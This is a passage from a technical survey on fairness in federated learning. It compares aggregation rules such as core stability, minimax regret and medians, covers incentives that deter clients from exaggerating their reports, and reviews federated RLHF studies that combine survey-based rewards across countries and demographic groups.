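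The discount is necessary because a stricter test would often be impossible to pass. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues give the example of n clients dividing a fixed total of 1, where each client's utility is its share. Any client could get 1 by deciding alone, but every division leaves at least one client with 1/n or less.

They prove that a core-stable model exists under fairly general conditions, which include all cases with convex losses. In those cases, the model that maximises the product of the utilities is core stable, and the proof is short. At the maximum x, every alternative x′ satisfies

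u_1(x′)/u_1(x) + … + u_n(x′)/u_n(x) ≤ n.

If a group S could block x, each of its |S| members would have a ratio of at least n/|S|, and at least one would have more. The group's ratios would add up to more than n, which contradicts the inequality. PropFair maximises the same product when clients have equal weights, so CoreFed, the training method that Ray Chaudhury and colleagues propose, also sets the filter to 3.9 when M = 60.

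Core stability is a weak requirement in this example, however. With M = 60, C could have a utility of 60 by itself, and a third of that is 20. C's utility at FedAvg's setting of x = 1 is 19.5, so C can just object. A and B together can object once their utility falls below 40, which happens above x = 6.3. Every setting from about 1.1 to 6.3 is therefore core stable, including those that equal weights and the egalitarian rule would choose. The range also depends on M. If M is 100, C's utility at x = 0 is 50, more than a third of 100. The filter could then be set to x = 0, giving A and B exactly what they want and C its highest loss, and still be core stable.

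The theorem is even weaker for neural networks. It rules out only objections in which a group prefers another model within a certain distance of the trained one, and the group must gain by an extra factor for its objection to count.

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues argue that core stability protects clients with good data from a client with noisy data. In a version of their example, two clients each have a loss of 1 under one model and 10 under another, while a noisy client has losses of 200 and 180. Both FedAvg and the egalitarian rule choose the second model, which slightly reduces the loss of a client that no model can serve well. The other two can object if two-thirds of their utility under the first model exceeds their utility under the second. This depends on M, the constant from which loss is subtracted to get utility. If each client has its own M, just above its highest possible loss,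 their utilities are about 9 and nearly 0, so they can object. If all clients share M = 201, their utilities are 200 and 191, so they cannot.

Their experiments used one value of M per dataset. In one test, three clients trained an image network on CIFAR-10. FedAvg gave them utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46, and CoreFed gave them 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32. The first client could probably have blocked FedAvg's model, since it only needed a utility above 0.75 by itself. In another test, they added noise to two clients' images. CoreFed raised the utility of the client with the most noise from 1.42 to 1.95 and lowered the other two clients' utilities by 0.02 and 0.03. This helps the worst-off client and harms the others only slightly, but it doesn't demonstrate the protection for clean clients that motivated the definition. They also checked the inequality above only against FedAvg's model, whereas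 stability requires it to hold for every group against every alternative model.

### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, gives groups similar protection without needing numerical utilities. A group with a given share of the voters can veto just under that share of the possible outcomes, and the core contains the outcomes that no group would veto. If the filter can range from 0 to 10, C, as one of three clients, can veto the third of the settings it likes least, those below 3.33. A and B together can veto the two-thirds they like least, those above 3.33, which leaves only 3.33.

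Here the veto core gives the same result as the sum under equal client weights, but it depends only on how each client ranks the settings. If C multiplied its reported loss by ten, the sum's result would move towards 10, while the veto core would stay the same.

The core depends on which outcomes are possible. If the filter could also take settings from −10 to 20, the groups would use part of their vetoes on settings that nobody wants, and every setting from 0 to 5 would be in the core. This would be a serious problem for a neural network, because most settings of its parameters produce useless models and many different settings compute the same function. A share of the parameter space is therefore a poor measure of a share of the real choices.

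### When clients can really leave

In practice, a client thinking of leaving compares the shared model with the one it would have afterwards, without any discount. Donahue and Kleinberg, in *Models of Fairness in Federated Learning*, analyse this choice for clients that each want to estimate a number from noisy data. The clients' true values differ, so pooling data reduces noise but pulls each client's estimate towards the others. An arrangement of clients into groups is stable if no client would prefer to move to another group that would accept it. Two of their examples, in which the noise in one data point has ten times the variance of the true values, show how the comparison can go either way:

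| Data points | Small client alone | Small client together | Large client alone | Large client together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 20 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 6 and 40 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.250 | 0.251 |

The figures are expected squared errors. Alone, a client with n data points has an error of 10/n. If the two clients have N data points in total and average their estimates by data size, a client's error is

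10/N + 2(n_other/N)²,

where n_other is the number of data points the other client holds. The first term is the remaining noise, and the second is the cost of including someone whose true value is different. When the large client doubles its data from 20 to 40 points, it dominates the average and the small client does better alone. The large client loses slightly too, because six more data points no longer reduce its noise enough to justify the bias.

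With two clients, both gain if 10N is greater than twice the product of their data sizes, and otherwise neither does, so they always agree on whether to join. With more clients, their interests can diverge, and the arrangement with the lowest average error is not always stable. Donahue and Kleinberg proved earlier that the worst stable arrangement has at most nine times the average error of the best one. This bound is reassuring mainly because it shows that the gap is limited, since an operator would be unlikely to accept nine times the error.

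Stability also limits how unequal the clients' errors can be. If a group averages by data size and every member does at least as well as it would alone, the ratio between two members' errors is at most the inverse ratio of their data. A client with a third as much data as another therefore has at most three times its error. In the second example, the small client's error is 6.89 times the large client's, although the large client has only 6.67 times as much data, and both would do better alone.

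These clients benefit from cooperation because each has too little data to identify its own best setting. C, by contrast, already knows that its best setting is x = 10. If C can set up its own filter at no cost, it will leave any arrangement that gives it another setting. Every client can therefore be guaranteed to gain only if sharing gives each one something it could not easily produce alone, such as more data or a lower cost.

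### Giving up the single model

Personalisation lets clients keep some of the benefits of shared training without accepting the same final model. In Ditto, a widely used method, each client trains a second model v_i that stays close to the shared model x. It minimises

f_i(v_i) + (λ/2)‖v_i − x‖².

A client trains alone when λ is zero and uses the shared model when λ is very large. In the filter example with x = 1 and λ = 1, A and B would use 0.5 and C would use 5.5. Every client's loss would be lower than with a shared filter at 1, and C's would fall from 40.5 to 10.1. With λ = 0, every loss would be zero. The only argument for a higher λ is that clients may have too little data to find their own optimum reliably.

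An intermediate option is to train a few models and let each client use the one that suits it best, as Li, Sanjabi and colleagues did when vehicle sensors chose among models with different values of q. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, train K models for m clients and prove a bound on how much the clients lose on average compared with each having its ideal model. The bound has two terms:

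((m − K)/m)Δ and a term of order √(Kd/n).

Δ is the largest loss any client would suffer from using another client's ideal model, d measures the model's complexity, and n is the average number of data points per client. Adding models reduces the first term but increases the second, because the same data must then train more models.

Two models are enough for the filter. Setting one to 0 for A and B and the other to 10 for C makes every loss zero, but the first term of the bound would still be 50/3, or about 16.7. The bound is loose here because it does not account for clients that agree with each other.

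FedFew, the method of Guo and colleagues, minimises a smooth approximation of the highest client loss when each client uses its best model. It is therefore an egalitarian rule for a set of models. Suppose a fourth organisation wants x = 3 and there are still two filters. The egalitarian rule sets one filter to 10 for C and the other to 1.5 for the remaining three, with losses of at most 1.1. Minimising an equally weighted sum would set the second filter to 1, favouring A and B. The organisations that share a filter must still be weighed against each other, but the weighting affects their losses much less than it would with a single filter. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on seven datasets, FedFew with three models outperformed the other methods. However, every client must train and upload all K models in each round.

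### The worst-off client of a fine-tuned language model

Small clients most need a guarantee, and two studies from 2026 examined how they fare when clients fine-tune a pre-trained language model together. In one, *When More Parameters Hurt* (Naseer and Shoaib, 2026), ten clients trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles into four topics. The smallest client had 118 articles and the largest had 34,742. After 50 rounds, average accuracy was 80.8%, but the worst-off client had only 30.7%. With a much simpler network trained from scratch on the same split, the worst-off client had 54.5%.

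To help the small clients, Naseer and Shoaib tried weighting each client by (1/n_i)^β instead of by its data size n_i. The smallest client had 1.8 times the weight of the largest at β = 0.1, and 17 times at β = 0.5. Both settings lowered the worst-off client's accuracy after 20 rounds, from 20.5% under FedAvg to 19.6% at β = 0.1 and 17.4% at β = 0.5. They concluded that the small client did poorly because of interference, in which the large clients' updates overwrote what it had learned, and suggested personalisation methods such as Ditto.

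The evidence against reweighting is weak. All the results come from one random split, and the worst-off client's accuracy swung between 15% and 32% in the later rounds of the main experiment, so differences of one to three points mean little. The new weights also applied only to the small set of parameters added to adapt the language model. The other trained parameters kept their data-size weights, so the large clients still dominated part of the model. Even so, if a client's low weight were the main problem, raising it from far below the largest client's weight to 17 times that weight should help noticeably.

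*Perplexity Predicts Protection* (Naseer, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, contradicts much of the first study. It covers 313 training runs on three text datasets, with five random splits for each main comparison and a stricter measure of how well each client is served. The pre-trained models usually helped the worst-off client more than the simple network did. The average cosine between the smallest client's update and the combined update was 0.013, so the two were almost at right angles, and the large clients' updates did not directly oppose the small client's.

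The choice of language model mattered more. On medical abstracts, compared with the simple network, a model pre-trained on medical text raised the worst-off client's score by 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a model pre-trained on tweets lowered it by 0.019. In all three datasets, the models that predicted the clients' text better before any training also gave the worst-off client a higher score.

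Naseer and colleagues found that Ditto, the remedy the first study had suggested, recovered little of the difference between training alone and FedAvg for the worst-off client. Even at the best of three values of λ, it recovered 12% on news, 5% on tweets and 4% on medical abstracts. The smallest client typically had about 20 examples, too few to train a good model of its own, and keeping that model close to the shared one helped only a little.

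Part of this result depends on how the clients were scored. The main measure tests a client's model on examples from the whole dataset and penalises it for confusing the client's classes with others. On the client's own held-out data, Ditto recovered 0%, −22% and 23%. Testing on the client's own data favours personalised models, but it also gives a perfect score to a model that always predicts the same class if the client has only that class.

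The second study did not test reweighting, and neither study involved real conflict, because every text had the same correct label for all clients. Under those conditions, a small client gains by staying with the shared model. If it wanted different answers from the others, the shared model would serve it badly however well it was trained, and 20 examples would still be too few to train a good model of its own. It would need partners that share its aims. Training a few models for many clients can group it with such partners, if enough exist.

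## Can clients' losses be compared, and can their reports be trusted?

Whether a server trains one model or several, it relies on the losses and updates that clients report. A loss of 20 at one hospital may not mean the same as a loss of 20 at another, because one hospital's records may be noisier or the model's mistakes there may be more serious. A client that knows how the server uses these reports may have reason to exaggerate them.

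### What each rule has to compare

The economist Kenneth Arrow assumed that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's, so only each person's own ranking of the options is meaningful. He proved that, with more than two options, no rule can then turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent social ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how people rank those two, and letting no single person dictate the result. Sen showed in 1970 that using numerical utilities instead of rankings doesn't avoid this impossibility as long as each person's numbers have their own arbitrary zero point and unit.

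The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that acceptable rules exist once some comparisons between people are meaningful. The utilitarian sum requires a common unit, so that a gain of one unit means the same for everyone, but people's zero points can differ. Maximin requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. Rules that add up transformed utilities, as q-FFL does with losses, require a common unit and a common zero point.

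Two changes to C's loss in the content-filter example show how much this matters. First, suppose errors in C's records add 20 to its loss at every setting. C still prefers x = 10, and moving the filter still helps or harms it by as much as before. Second, suppose C's loss is four times as large at every setting, perhaps because C counts each error four times. The table gives the setting that each rule chooses, with data-size weights where the rule uses weights. The Nash product multiplies the clients' gains over their disagreement points, which are their losses if there is no agreement. Before the changes, this loss is 60 for every client, and C's changes along with its other losses.

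| Rule | Original losses | 20 added to C's loss | C's loss multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 3.08 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 3.25 | 3.79 | 5.48 |
| Minimax | 5 | 7 | 6.67 |
| PropFair, M = 60 for every client | 1.91 | 2.93 | 5.38 |
| Nash product, each client's own disagreement point | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

Adding 20 to C's loss does not affect which setting minimises the sum, but the change of scale does. Both changes affect the setting that the minimax rule selects. At x = 7, all three organisations have a loss of 24.5, but 20 of C's loss is noise that no setting could remove. A and B are worse off than before only because C's records contain errors.

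The Nash product gives the same result in all three cases. It avoids Sen's impossibility result by giving up one of Arrow's conditions, since its ranking of two models depends on a third option, no agreement. PropFair loses this invariance because it uses the same M for every client. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, whose training method maximises the same product, point out that a core-stable model stays core-stable when one client's utility is multiplied by a constant. This holds when the whole utility M − f_i is multiplied, but multiplying f_i alone while M stays fixed does affect the result.

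Ignoring scale is right if C's loss is four times as large because C uses different units. But if C's mistakes do four times as much harm, a utilitarian should move the filter. The reported losses are identical in both cases, so the server needs outside information about what they measure.

### Minimising regret instead of loss

A client's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could give it. Subtracting this minimum removes the effect of noise, so a server that minimises the highest regret keeps the filter at 5 even when C has an unavoidable loss of 20. Minimising the weighted sum of regrets gives the same model as minimising the weighted sum of losses.

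Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show how noise can distort the minimax rule's choice. In their example, one group's data always equal 0.1, and the other's are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of both means. Choosing 0.3 gives the groups expected squared errors of 0.04 and 0.29, and choosing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the highest loss selects 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 but raises the other group's by 0.21. Minimising the highest regret selects 0.3.

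Regret also gives a more sensible answer in the example of Mohri and colleagues where client 1 always uses label 1 and client 2 uses each label half the time. The minimax rule set q, the probability of label 1, to ½. Client 2's loss cannot fall below log 2, so the two regrets are equal when

−log q = −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q) − log 2,

which gives q = 0.8. Both clients then have a regret of 0.22. This model favours client 1 even more than the pooled model does, which had q = ¾.

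But minimax regret can also choose badly. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models whose losses are 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 for one group, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 for the other. The models' highest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5, so the rule selects the second model. Compared with the third, the second model's loss is only slightly lower for the first group but 0.5 higher for the second. Minimising the highest loss selects the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

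The larger practical problem is finding each client's lowest loss. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) recommends regret for combining data from several sites, because minimising the highest loss can overfit to a few noisy sites. Estimating the minimum is feasible with a few large sites. But as *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) notes, Agarwal and Zhang's method fits a separate model to every group. That would take a lot of computation for thousands of clients and be unreliable for small ones. A model trained on a phone's 20 examples can often fit them perfectly. The phone's measured minimum is then zero, and subtracting it leaves the loss unchanged.

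Minimax regret does not correct for scale either. When C's loss is four times as large, it moves the filter to 6.67, just as minimax loss does. Dividing each client's regret by that client's maximum regret over settings from 0 to 10 would keep the filter at 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that such scales treat a modest person's satisfaction with cheap food as equal to that of someone who is satisfied only by caviar. For clients, the scale would give an organisation that barely cares about the filter as much influence as one that depends on it.

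### Weighting clients by the noise in their data

Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, use noise to set the clients' weights. In their method, UDJ-FL, each client first trains a model alone and computes v_i, the average entropy of that model's predictions on its own training data. A high v_i means that the model is often unsure of the label. The server then minimises a sum of terms of the form

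v_i^γ f_i^s.

Setting γ = 1 gives noisy clients more weight, and γ = −1 gives them less. Carey and Wu call γ = 1 egalitarian and γ = −1 utilitarian when s is 1. For Rawls's difference principle, they use γ = 1 and a large s. They also have a setting for desert, meant to give better performance to clients with better data.

They tested the method with five clients on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and on photographs of traffic signs, some with lens glare. Each cell gives the accuracy of the shared model on clean test images, then for the client with the noisiest data and for the one with the cleanest, in per cent:

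| Method | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93.8 / 87.3 / 96.0 | 97.7 / 93.6 / 97.1 |
| Agnostic | 91.0 / 91.2 / 91.3 | 97.0 / 95.7 / 95.0 |
| UDJ-FL, utilitarian | 93.0 / 84.6 / 94.8 | 98.6 / 97.8 / 97.7 |
| UDJ-FL, egalitarian | 92.4 / 90.1 / 93.7 | 98.0 / 97.9 / 97.6 |
| UDJ-FL, difference principle (s = 6) | 90.4 / 86.6 / 90.0 | 85.3 / 87.5 / 75.1 |
| UDJ-FL, desert | 88.2 / 64.7 / 95.6 | 89.4 / 46.3 / 98.3 |

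The egalitarian setting improved the noisiest client's accuracy on both datasets, but noise weights were not necessary for equal performance. With q = 0, q-FedAvg uses neither noise nor loss to set the weights, yet its accuracy across clients was as even as UDJ-FL's on the digits and more even on the traffic signs, where the standard deviation was 0.56 points for q-FedAvg and 0.94 for UDJ-FL.

The difference-principle setting lowered the noisiest client's accuracy on the traffic signs by six points compared with FedAvg, yet Carey and Wu report that it did best by their measure of Rawlsian fairness. That measure subtracts the other clients' average change in accuracy from the noisiest client's change, and the other clients lost about 14 points. Rawls's principle is about whether the least advantaged are better off, and the noisiest client was worse off in this test.

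It's also unclear what a noise score implies about fairness. For a hospital with poor brain scans, Carey and Wu suggest an egalitarian rule if it lacks the money for better equipment, and a rule based on desert if it chose to spend less. Its noise score v_i would be the same in both cases. The score doesn't identify clients with unusual aims either, since a client that labels its data consistently has little noise, however much it disagrees with the others.

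### Accuracy is a different measure

Researchers usually judge fairness by accuracy, although training minimises loss. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 121 papers and found that the dominant definition of performance fairness is low variance across clients in a measure such as accuracy or loss. Accuracy is hard to compare across clients, even though it always lies between 0 and 100%. A missed tumour and a wrongly suggested word each count as one error, and accuracy isn't adjusted for noise. If a client's labels are coin tosses, no model's expected accuracy can exceed 50%.

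Accuracy can also stay the same while the clients' losses change. In the example with one predictable client and one random one, any model with q above ½ predicts label 1, so its accuracy is 100% for client 1 and 50% for client 2. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers client 1's loss from 0.51 to 0.11 and raises client 2's from 0.71 to 1.20. An experiment that reports only accuracy would not show this trade-off between the clients.

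### When exaggeration pays

A client can deliberately change the scale of its loss. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, show that clients with different data have a reason to do this even if they care only about their own accuracy. In one example with four clients and quadratic losses, the model settles at x = 1.25 if every client is honest. If client 1, whose loss is lowest at x = 0, triples every gradient it sends, the model settles at 0.94 instead. Client 1's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while client 3's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The server receives the same gradients that an honest client with three times the loss would have sent.

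In the filter example, C can get its preferred setting of 10 under either of the main rules. With data-size weights, it trains as if it wanted x = 100, and the average is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Under the minimax rule, it pretends to want 20, because the midpoint between 0 and 20 is 10. If the server adjusts the weights in response to reported losses, C can send honest gradients and report a loss above 50 in every round. The adversary then moves all the weight to C, and the filter goes to 10.

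A and B can respond in the same way. Whatever the others claim, each client can move the filter to the setting it prefers by choosing the right claim, so no set of claims satisfies everyone. Chakarov and colleagues also analyse a game in which many clients estimate their own averages and may multiply their reports by a constant. In equilibrium, clients exaggerate on average, and every client has a higher error than if all had reported honestly.

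Limiting the size of updates restricts such manipulation. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) combines such a limit with a weighting rule, and proves that a client can then move the model by at most its weight times the limit. But a limit also affects honest clients with unusual aims. At x = 1, C's honest gradient is nine times as large as A's or B's. If the server capped every gradient at size 1, the filter would settle at 0.11, and C would lose most of the little influence it had.

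### Medians

A median is much harder to manipulate. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when at least three outcomes are possible, any rule that always selects a single winner from arbitrary rankings is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship. Moulin showed in 1980 that medians avoid both problems if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from a favourite point. The clients' preferences about the filter are single-peaked. If the median lies below the setting a client wants, the client can change it only by reporting a preference below the median, which moves the median further away.

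The clients want 0, 0 and 10, so the median is 0 whether C honestly reports 10 or claims 100. C's loss is 50, its highest under any of the rules so far.

The server can keep the median from ignoring C completely by adding fictitious voters, as Moulin also did. If it adds fixed votes at 3.33 and 6.67, the five votes are 0, 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10. The median is then 3.33, the same setting that minimises the sum with equal client weights. No client can improve this result for itself by lying. However, the designer chooses the fixed votes, and different ones would favour different clients.

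Medians work less well when models have more than one parameter. One option is to take the median of each parameter separately, but this can give a model that is worse for every client than the average. If three clients' optima are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the separate medians give (0, 0, 0), where half the squared distance to each optimum is 0.5. At the average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), it is 0.33.

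The geometric median avoids this problem by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' reports. With one parameter it equals the ordinary median, but in two or more dimensions a client can sometimes gain by lying. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) measure this gain by dividing the distance from the client's preferred point to the result when it is honest by the same distance when it lies. They prove that no finite bound on this ratio holds in all cases, even in two dimensions.

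Their other results are more encouraging. A minority of voters cannot move the geometric median wherever they like, even if they cooperate, whereas a single client can do that to an average. A liar can also gain a lot only if their target is in a very particular position. If there are many voters and their reports come independently from a smooth distribution, the gain from lying has, with high probability, a bound that depends on the distribution. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle. The best lie is to move one's report towards the dimension on which the others are most divided, so strategic voting could make the reports look more polarised than the voters are.

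These results assume that a voter wants the final parameters to be as close as possible to its target. But a neural network's loss may change greatly with some parameters and hardly at all with others. The geometric median also becomes easier to manipulate when voters care most about the dimensions on which they disagree. In the experiments of Chakarov and colleagues, taking the median of each parameter's gradient reduced the effect of exaggeration but did not eliminate the incentive to exaggerate.

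*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a median to train a model on ratings from people with different preferences. It finds an inherent trade-off between making honesty worthwhile and finding the best policy for the group. With its median-based method, people can gain less by lying as the amount of rating data grows.

### Overstated data

When the server weights clients by data size, a client can also gain influence by overstating how much data it has. If C claimed 300 data points instead of 100, its weight would be 0.25 and the filter would move from 1 to 2.5. This is less powerful than exaggerating updates, because no finite claim would move the filter to 10.

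Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, tested the effect on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which ten took part in each round. When one client reported three times its true data size, the shared model's accuracy fell by 2.6 points with FedAvg and by 3.2 to 3.8 points with three other methods. Their remedy, FedDua, estimates the true size from the client's update. If a client moves its model by Δ in one pass, the number of batches it processed is approximately

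Δ / (step size × average gradient × α),

where α corrects for the fact that successive gradients point in different directions. A small additional network on the client predicts α, and the server compares the prediction with values it obtained in its own training runs. With this check, accuracy stayed close to its level with honest clients.

A more careful liar could try to defeat this check by falsifying all the figures consistently, because the client also supplies the average gradient and α. Even an accurate estimate would measure how much training the client did, not how many distinct examples it has. For example, a client that included each data point nine times would really process nine times as many batches.

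Other quantities are harder to check. The rule in *Fairis* gives less weight to clients whose models treat demographic groups unequally, but each client computes its own score. Trivedi and colleagues assume that these scores are honest, and explain that detecting a forged score would require proof that the client had computed it correctly, not just confirmation of who sent it. The same applies to the losses in q-FFL and agnostic federated learning, and to the noise scores in UDJ-FL. Even such proof would not show that the data were genuine, since C could invent records that make it appear to want x = 20.

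### Paying for honest reports

If the server cannot verify reports, it may be able to make honesty worthwhile. Chakarov and colleagues propose that each client pay, in every round,

b(‖g_i‖² − the average of ‖g_j‖² over the other clients),

where g_i is the gradient it sends and b is a constant. Clients that send large gradients pay those that send small ones, and the server keeps nothing. For convex losses of a certain kind, they prove that a client's best response to honest clients is to be nearly honest, if b is large enough. In tests with three clients on images and text, sufficiently large payments removed the benefit of exaggeration.

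An honest client with unusual aims also sends large gradients. With equal client weights, the filter settles at 3.33, where the gradients of A, B and C are 3.33, 3.33 and −6.67. C, the organisation the filter serves worst, would pay 33.3b in every round to compensate A and B, which would receive 16.7b each. To choose b, the server must also know how much money a given change in the model is worth to a client, which is another comparison between clients.

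In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) reward clients for agreeing with each other. Two clients label the same item, and each earns 1 if their labels match. To remove the reward for repeating a common answer, the server subtracts 1 if their labels for two unrelated items match. Honest reporting earns the most if fewer than half of the clients deviate from it and every item has one true label that clients recognise better than chance.

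Those conditions suit apparent conflict, but in a real conflict the payments would encourage the minority to lie. Suppose the clients must label posts "allow" or "block". A and B agree on every post and would allow half of them, while C always disagrees with A and B. When A and B are paired, each expects to earn 1 − ½ = ½ per post. When C is paired with either of them, it expects −½ per post if it reports honestly and ½ if it copies their view.

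*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) uses data instead of money to reward honesty. Each client submits a dataset, and the server scores how far it departs from what the other clients' data predict. The worse the score, the less of the others' data the server uses to train that client's model. Honesty is then the best strategy, and every honest client does better on average than it would alone. But even honest submissions get imperfect scores, and the formula sets the penalty so that an honest client expects only half of the possible gain from sharing. The penalty also deters only clients that need the others' data, and C doesn't need it.

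## What happens when the clients are groups of people who want different answers?

In most of the experiments so far, each item had one correct label, but questions in opinion surveys have no correct answer. For example, when the Pew Research Center asks whether Germany has too much, too little or about the right amount of influence in the EU, opinion differs from country to country. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, turned such surveys into a federated problem with one client per country. They asked a shared language model what "a typical group" would answer, without naming the country, so a single answer has to serve countries that disagree.

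### Federated learning from human feedback

Developers often adapt a language model to people's wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, a reward function based on people's judgements scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF usually uses one reward function for everyone. In the federated version, each group supplies its own scores without sharing its preference data.

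Before this training begins, the server fine-tunes the language model on the most common answer to each question across all groups. The groups also use FedAvg to train PluralLLM, a small model that sees a few examples of a group's past answers and predicts what share of the group would choose each option on a new question. PluralLLM then stays fixed while four steps repeat:

1. The language model answers a batch of survey questions, and the server sends the answers to every group.
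2. Each group runs PluralLLM on examples from its own data and scores each answer by how closely it matches the predicted opinion of the group.
3. The groups return their scores, and the server combines them into one reward per answer.
4. The server updates the language model to raise this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

This procedure aggregates rewards rather than parameters. The groups never train the language model, so they have no local copies that could drift apart or average badly, and a group with faster computers gains no influence. A group's effective weight is how much the combined reward rises when that group's score rises. However, FedAvg's problems can still enter through PluralLLM. If it predicts a small group's opinions badly, the server will train the language model towards the wrong target for that group.

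### Rules for combining the scores

Let r_1, …, r_N be the groups' scores for one answer. The average rule uses (r_1 + … + r_N)/N as the reward, and the minimum rule uses the lowest score. Alpha aggregation, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers both:

(1/α) log[(exp(αr_1) + … + exp(αr_N))/N].

It is defined as the average at α = 0, and it approaches the minimum as α goes to minus infinity and the maximum as α goes to plus infinity. If a group's loss is 1 − r, a negative α gives the same rule as TERM with a = −α.

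MaxMin-RLHF (2024), an early egalitarian method for language models, learns a reward model for each group and updates the language model for whichever group is currently worst off. Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) uses no reward models and shifts weight towards groups with high losses. Both methods need all the groups' data in one place. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) also object that such methods consider only the worst-off group at each step.

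Their alternative, APPA, gives every group some weight. The server keeps a running record h_g of each group's average score, in which the latest round counts for 20%, and computes

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / (exp((1 − h_1)/0.1) + … + exp((1 − h_N)/0.1)).

The combined reward is then

log[(exp(α_1 r_1) + … + exp(α_N r_N))/N].

This formula resembles alpha aggregation, but the α_g are positive and add up to one, so with many groups each is small and the formula is close to a sum of the scores weighted in proportion to α_g. A group whose record is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. The server goes back to the plain average when the groups' scores are nearly equal, as measured by a fairness index. The index is the average over questions of 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean.

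These studies measure success by the average score of the worst-off group. The minimum rule doesn't directly maximise that average, because it takes the lowest group score separately for each answer. Suppose one model scores 1 with group A and 0.4 with group B on one question, and the reverse on another. A second model scores 0.5 with both groups on both questions. The minimum rule ranks the second model higher, although each group's average score is 0.7 under the first model and only 0.5 under the second.

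### The 2025 evaluation

The 2025 evaluation used Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, and 2,554 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. In one task, the model predicted the share of people choosing each option. In the other, it ranked the options from most to least popular. One measure for the ranking task, the Borda score, gives credit for each option in the right position, with more credit for the top positions. With four options, a random ranking scores 0.25 on average. When the Borda score was also the reward, the results were:

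| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-off country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule, an earlier version of APPA, had the highest average, but the worst-off country did slightly better under plain averaging. (The evaluation's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-off score, but the table lists that figure as its average.) The maximum rule rewards the model according to the country that likes an answer most, yet the worst-off country did no worse under it than under the minimum rule. The choice of rule mattered much less here than one would expect from theory.

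The adaptive rule probably did very little on the prediction task, because it reverted to plain averaging whenever the fairness index was at least 0.9. For two of the rewards, the index was already above that level before RLHF began, at 0.98 for Wasserstein distance and 0.97 for cosine similarity. With Wasserstein distance, where lower is better, the adaptive, average and minimum rules all had an average distance of 0.05 and a distance of 0.06 for the worst-off group. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys may be relatively favourable to agreement between groups.

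### What APPA gained and where it failed

For APPA, they raised the threshold to 0.99 and added two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. They also added OpinionQA, a collection of American surveys in which the clients are demographic groups such as Protestants, Republicans or people who earn over $100,000. A group's alignment score is its average reward over held-out questions, from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the average over groups and then the score of the worst-off group:

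| Test | Model | Before RLHF | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, predicting shares | Gemma | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| | Llama | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking | Gemma | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
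| | Llama | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, predicting shares | Gemma | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
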